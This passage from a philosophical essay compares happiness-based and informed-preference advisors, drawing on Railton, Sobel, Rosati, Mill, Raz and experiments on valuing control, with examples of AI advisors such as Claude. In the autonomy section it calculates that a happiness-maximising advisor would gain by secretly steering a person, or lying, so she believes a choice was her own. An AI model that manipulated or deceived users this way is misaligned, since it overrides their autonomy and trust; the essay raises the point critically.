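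It is hard to estimate from questionnaires how often an advisor would be wrong to assume that people choose what they expect to make them happiest. Somebody who says she'd take $140,000 and less sleep might feel differently after a month of getting up at four. She may also think the money is the sensible answer, or take "happier" to mean only being in a good mood, in which case her answers conflict partly because of how she understood the word. The medical students ranked real programmes, so there is much less doubt about their choices, but it is still unclear what they meant by happiness.

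None of these people had a forecast they could fully trust, either. The medical students were guessing how happy they would be at hospitals where they had never worked, but they knew which ones were famous. A student who puts prestige ahead of her own guess might not put it ahead of a forecast she knew to be right. Researchers could test this by giving people reliable forecasts before they decide and counting how many still choose the option that would make them less happy.

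## Advice based on what a better-informed self would want

Suppose a medical student knows from an accurate forecast that she would be happier at the friendly hospital, but she still prefers the famous one. A happiness advisor would still recommend the friendly hospital. A preference advisor recommends what a person would want for herself if she were better informed, so it would recommend the famous one, as long as her preference didn't depend on some other mistake. This second approach is the main rival to aiming at happiness, and philosophers have been working on it since the nineteenth century. They disagree about what "better informed" means and about why an informed person's wishes should decide anything for an uninformed one.

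### From Sidgwick to Railton

John Stuart Mill thought that if someone knows two things thoroughly and prefers one, leaving morality aside, that one does more for her good. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) traces modern theories of this kind to Mill's test and to Henry Sidgwick, who explained the good as what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting it would be like. The emotional forecast is hard to get. For example, a woman may know how often babies wake at night and what nurseries cost, and still have no idea how she would feel about her own baby.

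John Rawls applied the idea to whole lives in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which plan of life a person would rationally choose if she knew the relevant facts, and judged her actual life against that plan. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) proposes a more procedural test, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. A person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind and sees which of her desires survive. For example, a smoker might lose his desire for cigarettes after a month of picturing a lung ward whenever he reached for the packet.

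Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines an ordinary person, A, and A+, the same person with unlimited powers of thought and complete knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise he is dehydrated and that milk would make this worse and further upset his stomach. Lonnie-Plus knows both things, so he would want Lonnie to want water or some other clear drink. Another traveller, Tad, is in the same state but happens to want clear drinks, and he soon recovers while Lonnie stays listless. Railton says Tad does better because his wants fit his interests better, whether he understood his condition or was just lucky.

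### Why the informed self has to give advice

Becoming A+ changes a person so much that his wishes for himself may not suit A at all, so simply asking what A+ wants may not be enough. Railton points out that A+ already has all the information and so has no wish for more, while A might do well to want some. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics and come to enjoy proving complicated theorems. That self would love a hard problem to work on, but giving one to the labourer would do him little good.

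Railton therefore adds a step:

- Without the step: x is good for A if A+ would want x.
- With the step: x is good for A if A+ would want A to want x, supposing that A+ were to find himself in A's situation.

The labourer's informed self can keep his theorems and recommend something the labourer would get more out of, perhaps including an evening class.

Railton treats the wishes of A+ as evidence of what is good for A, not as what makes it good. Lonnie's dehydration, digestion and tastes make water good for him, and Lonnie-Plus wants him to have it because of those facts. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed physicist might put the probability of some event at one fifth because the atoms really have that chance. Since a person's tastes help determine what is good for them, different people can have very different interests, including unattractive ones. Railton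 accepts this, and would rather call a cruel desire morally bad than insist that satisfying it could never be good for the person who has it.

A preference advisor can use the same formula as a happiness advisor, with a different quantity in it. Let W⁺(*o*) stand for how much the informed self wants outcome *o* for the actual person. The advisor recommends the option with the highest

Σ P(o | a) × W⁺(o)

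Economists commonly obtain numbers like W⁺ by asking people to choose between gambles. The woman in our example can keep her present job or move to the city, where she has a 60 percent chance of doing well. We can assign the good outcome in the city a value of 1 and the bad one 0. If her informed self would want her to move only if the chance of success were at least 70 percent, then her present job is worth 0.7. The city job is worth 0.6, so this advisor tells her to stay, whereas the happiness advisor told her to go.

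If her informed self chooses consistently between gambles, those choices determine how far apart the outcomes are. The happiness advisor had to assume that the points on its scale were equally spaced.

### Living every possible life

Sobel is now sympathetic to informed-desire theories, but in 1994 he published one of the best-known attacks on them. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum summary of that article by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, sets out its main argument. Some facts about a life are available only to someone who has lived it. So a woman's informed self would have to live every life open to her in order to compare them, and there are two ways to arrange this.

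She could live them one after another, remembering the earlier ones, but then their order matters. In Sobel's example, someone who remembers dozens of kisses from other lives can't find out what a first kiss would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. Ten lives can come in more than 3.6 million orders, and nothing guarantees that she would reach the same verdict after each. Railton had noticed that his account might depend on the order in which A learns things, and he called the possibility that the order makes no difference in the end "a big 'if'".

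Alternatively, she could forget each life before starting the next. Every first kiss would then feel like a first kiss, but she couldn't compare her present life with the others because she wouldn't remember them. If she gets all her memories back at the end, she judges the lives from a point of view that she had in none of them. If she gives a verdict during each life instead, the verdicts may conflict, and somebody has to decide which one counts.

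Connie Rosati published a related objection in 1995. Norlin's review of her article (1995) explains it by contrasting two choices. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever she orders, but someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness is choosing which sensibilities to have. An advisor who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so adaptable that she might have no character of her own with which to prefer either. David Velleman had argued in 1988 that nobody can know everything without large changes to her psychology, and that what she ends up wanting might depend on which changes she undergoes.

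Norlin doubts that Rosati proves an ideal advisor impossible, since she mainly shows that trying to imagine one is vexing. There are also several ways to demand less of the advisor. Gwern argues that Sobel's objections lose their force if the informed self may make some mistakes, and that hardly any ethical theory could satisfy a demand for infallible judgement. Anton Tupa, one of the writers Gwern discusses, thinks that the informed self could assess a life accurately without living it, because knowing what something is like isn't the same as evaluating it. A surgeon who has never had appendicitis can still judge that a patient would be better off without it, although it's less clear that she could judge a marriage the same way.

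Stephen Campbell, whom Gwern also discusses, has the informed self compare lives in pairs. A life gets two points if it is clearly better than the other, one if neither is clearly better, and none if it is clearly worse. If she can't tell which of X and Y is better, or which of Y and Z, but can tell that X is better than Z, then X gets 3 points, Y gets 2 and Z gets 1. She still has a sensible ranking despite the near-ties. She can also compare two lives without experiencing both at once, just as people can tell whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry without tasting both at the same moment.

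Campbell's judge, however, decides which life *feels* better. Two judges with perfect memories could agree that a monk's days felt pleasant but disagree about whether they would want to be monks. Campbell's reply therefore helps a happiness advisor more than a preference advisor, which needs to know what the informed self wants after these experiences.

One reader of Gwern's summary suggested that a theory of welfare doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. A good definition of "bald" doesn't settle whether every person is bald. Likewise, if some better-informed versions of a woman recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. This view of welfare is reasonable, but an advisor that adopts it will have no recommendation for her in those cases, which may include some of her hardest decisions.

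The most practical reply is to require less information. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, and that she might accept a theory based on everything the person is capable of knowing. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* distinguishes informed preferences from ideal ones, and argues that theories based on informed preferences are more plausible than their critics claim. A woman choosing between two flats needs to know about the rent and the damp, but she doesn't need to have lived every life available to her. Someone then has to decide how much information is enough, though. If she would prefer one flat after learning ten facts and the other after learning an eleventh, the advisor's recommendation depends on whether the eleventh is required.

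### Whether to take the informed self's word

Even if an ideal advisor is possible, the actual person may not care what that advisor wants. Rosati's example, in Norlin's account, is a person who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her informed self must have empathy to understand how this makes the friends feel. If the actual person has none, she may not care that an empathetic version of her would want her to be more tactful. Someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because a chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to. Rosati also points out that informing someone could give her traits she would find repugnant.

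Experience can change a person's desires in harmful ways as well as harmless ones. If a man's informed self has lived through a heroin addiction, he knows more about heroin than the man does, but he may also have come back with a craving for it, which isn't knowledge. Railton's account helps a little, since A+, the informed version of a person A, is supposed to consider what he would want in A's place. But Railton admits that A+ may be unable to set his own desires aside completely, and compares this to a measurement that disturbs what it measures.

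The comparison with chocolate seems unfair to most advice of this kind. Lonnie would presumably care a great deal that his informed self wanted him to drink water, since he wants to feel better. Sobel says a visitor would be strange if he refused to ask locals about restaurants because their information might give him desires that seemed alien. Rosati herself allows that an informed self can have authority if she addresses the concerns that made the person want better information. The tactless woman might listen if she had been wondering why her friends had stopped calling.

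Rosati also worries that these theories identify a person with her current desires, although she may have an ideal of herself that conflicts with them. A lazy man may wish he were someone who gets up at six. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that such ideals are part of what motivates a person, so an informed self should take them into account.

Shemmer raises a different worry, that the informed self may not want what is good for the actual one. If John wants his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, it doesn't follow that sweeping is good for the neighbour. An informed self might similarly want leisure for himself and hard labour for his actual counterpart. Stipulating that the informed self is benevolent, the obvious solution, would make the theory circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for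 him, and that is what the theory was supposed to explain.

More alarmingly, the informed self might want the actual person dead. Sobel suggested in 1994 that someone with vastly greater powers might find the actual person's life pitifully limited, much as some people think they would rather die than live with severe brain damage. Gwern dismisses this as treating an idealised judge too much like a human being. Someone designing an advisor can give that answer, because they can leave out the contempt, but Railton can't use it as easily, because A+ is meant to be A himself with better information, and A might well react that way. The best protection is again to ask A+ what he would want if he were in A's position, with A's powers and pleasures, and to hope that he can imagine it fairly.

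### Why informed wishes should count for more

If what people want determines what is good for them, it isn't obvious why the advisor should consult an imaginary, better-informed version of them rather than go by what they actually want. The philosopher David Enoch made this point in 2005 with the example of a watch. It makes sense to put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be right and nobody would need to improve the watch. Similarly, giving people better information makes sense if their desires are a way of detecting what is good for them. But if their desires *make* things good for them, Enoch sees no reason to improve those desires first, apart from a wish to avoid embarrassing results.

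Sobel answers that an uninformed desire often isn't for the thing in question. A woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage she falsely imagines. *On the limits of idealized values* gives an odder case. Alfred wants his new puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a simple robot built by mischievous aliens, and he would stop caring about its happiness if he knew. In both cases the informed desire fits its object better than the actual one. Sobel compares this to a fair test of ice cream, in which people rinse their mouths between flavours. The organisers can see why the taste of toothpaste would spoil the result without knowing in advance which flavour somebody prefers.

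Sobel's argument supports correcting people's mistakes about their options. It gives less support to Railton's appeal to complete knowledge of everything, because full information can also change desires that involve no mistake. Someone who loves oysters may be right about how they taste and how they affect her. Complete and vivid knowledge of an oyster's digestion might still make her never want to eat one again, but it is hard to believe that oysters were therefore never good for her.

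Donald Hubin suggests counting only what people actually want for its own sake, and using information to find the best means to it. On this view, Lonnie wanted to feel better all along and was only wrong about the milk. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, insists that the standard for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to her own ends, which also favours staying close to her actual desires. The drawback is that an advisor would have little to tell someone about good things she has never thought of wanting. Sobel's example is a man who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. Hubin could reply that the man already wants to eat things he enjoys. That reply works for pineapple, but it may not work for someone who has never wanted anything like having a child.

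### Wants about people you never see again

Better information also doesn't solve the problem that people want things that don't seem to affect how well their own lives go. In a well-known example from Parfit, you meet a stranger on a train who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. He recovers, but you never hear of him again. You got what you wanted, yet hardly anyone thinks your life went better because of it. A perfectly informed version of you might still want him to recover.

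One response is to count only what the person knows about, but then the deceived father would again have lost nothing. James Griffin gives an example that contrasts with the stranger on the train. If Bertrand Russell's campaigning made nuclear war much less likely, Griffin thinks this was good for Russell even though he could never know it. The difference may be that Russell gave years of his life to disarmament, whereas you spent an hour on a train. Philosophers have tried many ways to separate the wants that matter to a person's welfare from the rest, and Sobel admits that this has proved difficult.

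The difficulty is smaller for an advisor than for a theory of welfare. The woman deciding whether to give her brother a kidney might still want to give it after learning everything about the risks. A preference advisor can then tell her to go ahead because that is what she wants on full reflection, without claiming that the operation is better for her. The difficulty arises only if the advisor begins its advice with "Better for you", as the earring does.

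### Happiness as an informed verdict

Jussi Suikkanen has proposed a theory on which happiness itself depends on an informed self. It starts from the idea that happy people are satisfied with how their lives compare with their plans. Fred Feldman had objected that many people who may be perfectly happy are too absorbed in what they are doing to make plans or compare their lives with them. Asking how they would judge their lives if they stopped to think changes the lives being judged. A spontaneous woman who had to write a life-plan might well conclude that her life was no longer going as she wanted, because she did not want to spend it making plans.

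Suikkanen (2019), in *The advice models of happiness*, avoids this as Railton does, by separating the judge from the person judged. An idealised version of the woman draws up a plan based on her cares and concerns, and compares her actual life with it. She is happy if the two match. She can remain spontaneous because her idealised self does the planning.

Feldman's new objection was that the idealised version must either include impossible things in the plan or leave them out. He used three characters:

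| Person | How he really is | If the plan has only possible things | If it has impossible things too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoky, dying after years of heavy smoking | Miserable | Happy | Unhappy |
| Luckless, born with a painful condition | Miserable | Happy | Unhappy |
| Mr. Chipper, as healthy, wealthy and wise as anyone can be | Very happy | Happy | Unhappy |

If the plan leaves out everything impossible, Smoky and Luckless are already doing as well as they can, so their lives match it. If it includes imaginary pills and investments that would improve even a perfect life, Mr. Chipper's life falls short of it.

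Suikkanen answers that what belongs in a person's plan depends on how much the person cares about it, not on whether it is possible. Luckless deeply wants a life without pain, so his plan includes one even though he can't have it. Mr. Chipper merely "might like" to be healthier, and such idle wishes aren't part of a plan. Suikkanen thinks it would be fair to call Mr. Chipper unhappy if he longed for impossible health and knew he would never have it.

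The theory handles all three cases well, but they are easy because each character's feelings and deepest wants agree. The poor and miserable painter is a harder case. She cares about painting above almost everything, so her idealised version could approve of her life, and the theory would then count her as happy despite her misery. If her idealised version thinks she also cares deeply about feeling better, the theory might count her as unhappy, but the answer would still depend on how much she cares about her misery rather than on how bad it feels.

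An advisor that used Suikkanen's theory would still recommend "whatever will make you happiest", but it would mean something close to what a preference advisor means. The theory therefore mostly renames the preference target rather than uniting it with happiness. It also differs from Railton's version, because Suikkanen's judge builds the plan from what the person already cares about, whereas Railton's better-informed self, A+, could want A to acquire a taste for something new. Someone who wants to know how cheerful the city job would make her can't learn that from the verdict of Suikkanen's judge or A+, unless feeling cheerful is what she most wants.

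### Both advisors and the four tests

Neither advisor passes all four tests without help, and they need it in different places.

| Test | Happiness advisor | Preference advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Rests on one definite ranking | Passes once somebody has chosen a measure and a scale | Passes where the person's informed selves agree |
| Fits together over time | Passes if it counts happiness over the whole life | Can fail if it follows her latest informed wishes |
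| Stays true once given | Must allow for the effect of its words, and may have to lie | Must allow for the same effect, but won't lie if her informed self objects to lies |
| Gives a recognisable reason | Fails for people who set their happiness aside | Usually passes, but can fail if information has changed what she cares about |

Both advisors have difficulty when a person's preferences change, and more information does little to help. The woman who wants to be married only when she isn't could know everything about both lives and still keep changing her mind. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that the problem goes deeper than finding a stable standard, because we risk incoherence if we accept both that a person's preferences determine what is better for her and that her desires determine what is good for her. Suikkanen leaves open whether his idealised judge should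 consider only a person's current fundamental desires or also her future ones.

An advisor that follows people's preferences could become consistent by following the informed wishes of one particular self, such as the person at twenty. Carroll and colleagues' example of Derek, who dreamed of being a poet but would hate it, shows the danger of obeying early wishes. Being fully informed would remove some of that danger, since the young Derek would know how much he was going to hate it. But he might still want to write poems however unhappy it made him, and it isn't clear why the older Derek should stay unhappy to fulfill that wish.

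The contrary man who can't enjoy an outing once an advisor has recommended it causes trouble for both advisors. If enjoyment is all he wants from his Sunday, the preference advisor faces the same numbers. But most people would presumably want an advisor not to deceive them, even if they never found out. For them, honesty is part of the preference advisor's aim, not only a means to happiness. A preference advisor also doesn't need to keep reminding people that they are supposed to be enjoying themselves.

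Some difficulties arise only for an advisor that targets happiness. The preference advisor doesn't need a neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant feeling, or a reason to prefer total happiness to mean happiness. It can tell Yudkowsky to refuse the discovery pill, and the teacher to stay with her pupils, if that is what they would want with full information. But it would also recommend the pleasure electrode to someone who wanted it after full reflection, and it is no more certain to reject a pill that changes what a person wants than the happiness advisor is.

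The preference advisor does best on the fourth test, but Shemmer shows how it can still fail. He imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. The convert wants his actual self to convert too, but the actual self has no reason to, even after hearing what the convert wants. Shemmer proposes that an informed self should give advice only if someone the actual person reasonably trusts could see a justification for it. The person needn't follow the whole argument himself, just as Lonnie needn't understand dehydration if he trusts a doctor who does. Without some such limit, an advisor could justify almost any recommendation by claiming that the person would want it if he knew what the advisor knows.

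## Deciding for oneself and handing decisions over

Both the happiness advisor and the preference advisor judge a recommendation mainly by what the person ends up with. Suppose a woman lives in a flat that suits her perfectly. She might have found it after three weekends of viewings, or moved in because an infallible advisor gave her the address. The flat is the same either way, and it isn't obvious that she would lose anything by skipping the viewings.

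### Three reasons to decide for oneself

People who think she did lose something may mean that deciding is useful, because it teaches her what she likes and keeps her in practice. They may mean it feels good, as planning a holiday sometimes feels better than the holiday. Or they may mean that autonomy, running one's life by one's own judgement and choices, is part of a good life even if she feels no benefit from it. A happiness advisor can accept that deciding is useful and pleasant without changing its rule, but it can't accept that autonomy is good in itself.

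In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill first argues that customs may suit most people and still not suit someone with an unusual character. This objection would not apply to a perfect advisor, because it knows the person it is advising. Mill then argues that people exercise perception, judgement and even moral preference only by making choices, and that these powers, like muscles, improve only with use. The wasted brains of the earring's wearers in Scott Alexander's story could illustrate this second argument.

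Mill then admits that someone who never chose for himself might still follow a good path and stay out of harm's way, but asks what would become of "his comparative worth as a human being". He imagines machines in human form that build houses, fight battles and even say prayers, and thinks that replacing even rather unimpressive people with them would be a considerable loss. How far this argument departs from happiness as the standard is debatable. Mill regarded utility as the final test in ethics, but in the chapter's title he calls individuality one of the elements of well-being, which suggests that he saw it as more than a means.

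In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Autonomy requires adequate mental abilities, a decent range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit with plenty of food, who can decide only things like when to eat and when to scratch his ear. He also imagines a woman on an island who is constantly hunted by a fierce animal, so every decision she makes is about staying alive. Neither has much autonomy, though both make choices all day.

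By this standard, a new wearer of the earring is still autonomous, since she can refuse any piece of advice, and authors also take suggestions from editors. She loses her autonomy later, when she no longer has the mental abilities it requires. Raz also holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something worthwhile, so he doesn't have to say that choosing one's own way into misery is better than taking good advice.

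Raz's argument has a weak point, though, because it relies partly on the claim that people can't do well without autonomy in a society like ours, which expects them to choose their own jobs and partners. That might no longer be true in a city where everyone owned a reliable earring. Someone who thinks autonomy would still matter there needs to say, with Mill, that directing one's own life in itself makes one better off, and it is hard to offer further proof to anyone who doesn't already find this plausible.

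### The happiness advisor's reply

A defender of the happiness advisor can answer that the advisor already takes autonomy into account. If people enjoy deciding for themselves, that enjoyment is part of their happiness, so the advisor will interfere only when its advice adds more happiness than the interference takes away.

Suppose the advisor knows of an evening class that would give a man a happiness of 7, while the class he would pick for himself would give him 5. Let *b* stand for the extra happiness he gets from deciding for himself. The advisor should speak only if

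7 > 5 + b

If *b* is 1, his own choice is worth 6 in total, so the advisor recommends the other class. If *b* is 3, his own choice is worth 8, so the advisor stays silent. This advisor would give a keen amateur cook no advice about his cooking but would choose an insurance policy for someone who hates paperwork, roughly as a considerate friend would.

But the man gets this extra happiness from *feeling* that he has decided. If the advisor can arrange for him to find the better class and think it was his own idea, he gets both benefits.

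| Value of feeling that he decided (*b*) | His own choice | Open advice | Secret steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 10 |

In this table, silence is never the best policy. The more the man values deciding for himself, the more the advisor gains by steering him in secret, for instance by making sure he never sees the other brochure. As with lying, the risk of discovery matters little to an advisor with perfect forecasts. The happiness advisor therefore gives no weight to autonomy beyond the man's experience of it.

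The same applies to a loss that nobody feels. The earring's wearer doesn't notice that she is losing her judgement, and each day is at least as pleasant as the one before. Her happiness doesn't fall, so the advisor counts no loss. If it stopped her from deciding anything for forty years and she never minded, it would score that outcome the same as one in which she kept her judgement and was equally happy.

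A hedonist will say this is the right answer and seems wrong only because we imagine the wearer noticing what has happened to her. This objection has some merit, since it's hard to picture losing one's mind without picturing how awful it would be. But most people who think the deceived father lost something when his children stopped loving him don't base that judgment on imagining him finding out. They can consistently say the same about the wearer.

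It also matters whether she wanted to run her own life. If she did, a preference advisor would count the loss even though she never felt it. If she would happily have given up every decision knowing all the consequences, only someone who puts autonomy on an objective list of goods can say she was worse off.

### A diary that answers back

In 2026 readers of the story argued about this with a real assistant in mind. One reader had used Claude, a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic, as an interactive diary for a couple of months. This reader was finishing tasks put off for years, keeping up new habits, and feeling less drawn to playing video games for more than eight hours a day. It was also spring, when the reader usually has more energy, so Claude may not have caused all of the improvement.

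Whenever the writer admitted failing at something, Claude replied either that the day had gone well enough or that a smaller task might be manageable now. The writer had started to believe these replies, and predicted that their perfectionism would fade. They were sad about losing it but expected to be happy about the change afterwards, like the monk who comes to love the monastery.

The writer did not hand everything over to Claude. They would ask for feedback on job offers but make the choice themselves, and they thought it would be very wrong to let Claude write an essay like the one they were writing. They were uncomfortable to find that Claude's interpretations of art were usually better than their own. They couldn't tell whether Claude was like training wheels, which a cyclist eventually removes, or whether their own willpower was like a muscle that weakens without use.

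A reader replied that many of the traits that make us who we are probably aren't necessary for our happiness. The earring would let a wearer stay sarcastic or fond of bad puns only while that made her happiest. Otherwise it would give her a different character, and once it controlled her muscles she might not notice the change. The reader thought this applied even more to Claude, which has a definite personality of its own.

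That is a good argument against handing every decision to an advisor whose target is happiness. It is a weaker objection to the diary, because Claude was helping with plans the writer had already made.

The best-known defender of the earring, who takes stimulants for attention deficit disorder, relied on this difference. The drugs help him do things he also wants to do when he isn't taking them, so he sees them as removing an obstacle without changing his goals. He pointed out that people already delegate a great deal, since nobody consciously works out which muscles to contract to pronounce a word. He also compared the earring to a wheelchair, which may let a partly paralysed man's legs waste further but takes him where he wants to go.

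The wheelchair comparison helps show what the defence assumes. The man in the wheelchair still chooses where to go. If the chair chose for him, we'd want to know much more before calling it an aid. The earring does choose for its wearer, and it would tell her to drop an ambition that stood in the way of her happiness.

The comparison with Magnus Carlsen copying a chess engine is relevant to delegation as well as identity. The defender answered that someone who only wants to win should use the engine and someone who enjoys chess should play. Another reader was strongly tempted to wear the earring for practical tasks but not at all while playing his favourite video game, and he took this as support for the story's warning.

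A person who only wants a result, such as a completed tax return, loses little by handing the task over, but doing so defeats the purpose if she wants to do it herself. Most of what people care about involves both kinds of wanting. A father may want his daughter's birthday party to go well and also want to be the one who organised it. If an advisor dictated every detail, the party would be better, but less of it would have come from him. Some people would feel this way about their whole lives, and others about very little outside their hobbies.

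### One day a week

Many people who would refuse to hand over every decision might still accept some help. The reader who planned to wear the earring only a day or two a week wanted something like this, and another said he would wear it until he reached a modest level of financial security and then take it off.

If every day is independent of the others, limited use is never the happiest policy. Suppose that a day of following advice is worth 7 and a day of deciding for herself is worth 5 + *b*, where *b* is again the pleasure of deciding. A week with one day of advice is worth, on average,

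[7 + 6 × (5 + b)] / 7

This always falls between 7 and 5 + *b*. When *b* is 1, it is about 6.1, so she would be happier with the earring on all week. When *b* is 3, it is about 7.9, so she would be happier without it.

Limited use can be the best option only if one day affects another. Suppose *b* is 1, and by watching what the earring recommends on Sundays she learns to choose better, so that her own choices are worth 6.5 instead of 5. Her average is then (7 + 6 × 7.5) / 7, or about 7.4, which is better than wearing the earring all week or never wearing it. She would learn nothing from a series of clicks, which is another reason to want explanations.

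Staying in practice at making decisions also protects a wearer if the earring breaks or gets lost. If that could never happen, a wearer who wanted only to be happy would have little use for her own judgement. But suppose there is a 10 percent chance that she will lose the earring and have to manage alone for twenty years, with a yearly happiness of 6 if she is in practice and 3 if she isn't. Staying in practice then adds an expected 0.1 × 20 × 3 = 6 points of happiness. If the practice itself lowers her happiness by 4 points over her lifetime, even a happiness advisor will tell her to make some of her own decisions. If the chance of losing the earring is only 5 percent, the expected gain falls to 3 points, and the advisor will tell her not to keep in practice.

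A limit on time is also easy to get around. A woman who wears the earring only on Sundays could spend each Sunday getting instructions for the other six days. A limit on subject matter, such as asking about flights but never about friends, would protect more of her life, and so would a limit on the advisor's role. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI companies should offer an optional mode that aims at a user's long-term well-being. The user would choose whether the assistant carries out her requests, thinks a problem through with her, or challenges her like a coach, and she could always overrule it. They object to treating autonomy as mere obedience to the user, since she can stay in control even when the assistant disagrees with her.

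An advisor that maximises happiness will recommend keeping to any limit she sets on its use only while that limit makes her happiest. If she would be happier wearing it all the time, then on her first Sunday it will tell her to wear it on Monday too. She can then keep to her limit only by ignoring some of its advice.

### What people will pay to keep control

Economists have measured how much money people will give up to keep control of a decision. In *The Control Premium* (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The researchers also asked each participant to estimate both people's chances of answering correctly. To maximize their expected earnings given these beliefs, participants should have bet on themselves 56.4 percent of the time, but they did so 64.9 percent of the time. On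 average, they were willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of their expected earnings from the bets to stay in control.

Because the comparison uses each person's own beliefs, ordinary overconfidence can't explain the difference. But betting on one's own answer isn't quite the same as making a choice. Some people may have enjoyed betting on themselves, or disliked depending on a stranger's knowledge.

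Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Holger Herz came closer to measuring the value of a decision itself in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). One participant, the principal, could either choose a project and how much effort to put into it, or let another participant, the agent, choose both. More effort made success more likely. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the decision. At exactly that level, she should be indifferent between keeping control and giving it up.

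The researchers then turned both possibilities into lotteries with the same chances and sums of money, but no decision for anyone to make. They asked the principal what certain payment would be as good to her as each lottery. If she had cared only about the money, she should have valued the two equally. On average, the lottery that matched giving up control was worth about 17 percent more to her. At that average, a principal who valued the lottery from keeping control at 100 had, in effect, insisted on 117 before she would let somebody else decide.

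Both experiments suggest that many people value control as more than a way to get better results. However, the researchers can't tell from a payment why the person made it. She may expect to enjoy deciding, and a happiness advisor would already count that enjoyment, or she may value deciding even if she doesn't enjoy it. The sums were also small, and the alternative was to let another fallible person with their own interests decide. Someone who would pay 17 percent to keep a stranger from choosing a project might still be willing to let an infallible advisor choose her pension.

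### Why a calculation feels wrong

In *Uncomfortable Decisions*, Bloom and Paul retell a joke about a behavioural economist who is agonising over a job offer. A friend reminds her that she studies decisions for a living, and tells her to list the pros and cons, weight each one and add them up. "For God's sake," she shouts, "this is serious!"

The psychologist Paul Bloom and the philosopher L. A. Paul think the joke works because we want to make important decisions ourselves. We happily use reviews, statistics and lists of pros and cons as information, but we don't want to make the decision based on them alone. People will toss a coin to choose between the opera and the theatre, but they are uncomfortable tossing one to decide whose life to save.

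Doubts about accuracy don't seem to be the main reason people hesitate to hand decisions over. Someone who hates cheese is right to distrust reviews of a cheese restaurant, but nobody's tastes are so unusual that they should prefer the hotels everyone else calls disgusting. Bloom and Paul imagine a website that chooses books for you better than you can, so that you enjoy them more and learn more from them. If you wanted only to be happier, you should always let it choose, but they suspect that many people would still hesitate.

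They distinguish two things that people may want. Autonomy, as they use the word, means making the decision yourself, even for a silly reason such as liking the name of a hotel. Authenticity means choosing with a real understanding of what each option would be like for you, which you get by imagining yourself living it. If an AI compares the economist with thousands of similar people, accepts the job with the highest score and declines the other, she has neither autonomy nor authenticity. If the AI only gives her the scores and she picks the job herself, she has autonomy without authenticity.

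Bloom and Paul disagree about whether that is enough. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable with the scores as long as they made the final choice and the scores covered purpose and meaning as well as happiness. Paul thinks numbers can't capture what matters about a new life. In her example, an AI predicts a happiness score of +4 for someone if they become a dentist and +2 if they become a pianist. Choosing dentistry because of the scores might replace what that person cares about now instead of satisfying it. Both accept that only research can establish what people really want here.

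One point in favor of Bloom's position is that people nearly always choose without fully knowing what a new life will be like. If an authentic choice requires that knowledge, hardly anyone has married or had a first child authentically, and it seems harsh to blame an advisor for failing to provide that knowledge.

Bloom and Paul also mention the well-established finding that after people choose between two things they like about equally, they like the chosen one more and the rejected one less. This happens even when they don't know what they are picking. Part of the extra happiness from deciding may therefore come from believing that one has made a choice. This makes secret steering more tempting for a happiness advisor, since a person who only thinks she chose may get the same benefit.

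### When there is nothing for the advisor to find

So far the advisor has always known of a better option, but some philosophers think that many of life's biggest decisions don't have one. *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* (Kozlovski 2023) describes someone who must choose between working as a musician and as an accountant, where only artistic pleasure and financial security matter. The two jobs may be "on a par", Ruth Chang's term for options, like Simone's two possible lives, that aren't equal even though neither is better.

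Chang thinks the person can commit himself to one of the options rather than toss a coin, and that committing gives him a new reason to choose it. Kozlovski compares ordinary decisions to detective work, because there is an answer to find, and hard choices to writing the next line of one's own story. An AI could name one of the two jobs, but no amount of data would make its answer the right one. Kozlovski thinks a person who let it decide would give up part of his power to shape who he is.

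Kozlovski argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on whether there is a best option to find. He doesn't think high stakes are a good reason to keep a decision, since people already let algorithms trade shares and drive cars. Nor does it matter to him that a decision is personal, because if one job really were ideal for you, it would be absurd to ignore that.

In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) allows AI a larger role in hard choices. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might talk to a chatbot and realise that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others. She might also adopt a reason that first appeared in the chatbot's text. Villiger thinks it can become her own if she recognises it as a reason and endorses it, but not if she asks what to do and simply accepts the answer. If she doesn't want to commit to either career, the AI can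 at most pick one arbitrarily, as a coin toss would.

An advisor may also fail to notice that a choice is hard. Villiger points out that if a man commits to tennis when tennis and football are on a par, he will choose tennis again next week, just as he would if he had always preferred it. An AI that learned from his behaviour would conclude that tennis was better for him and keep recommending it, even though he could just as reasonably have committed to football.

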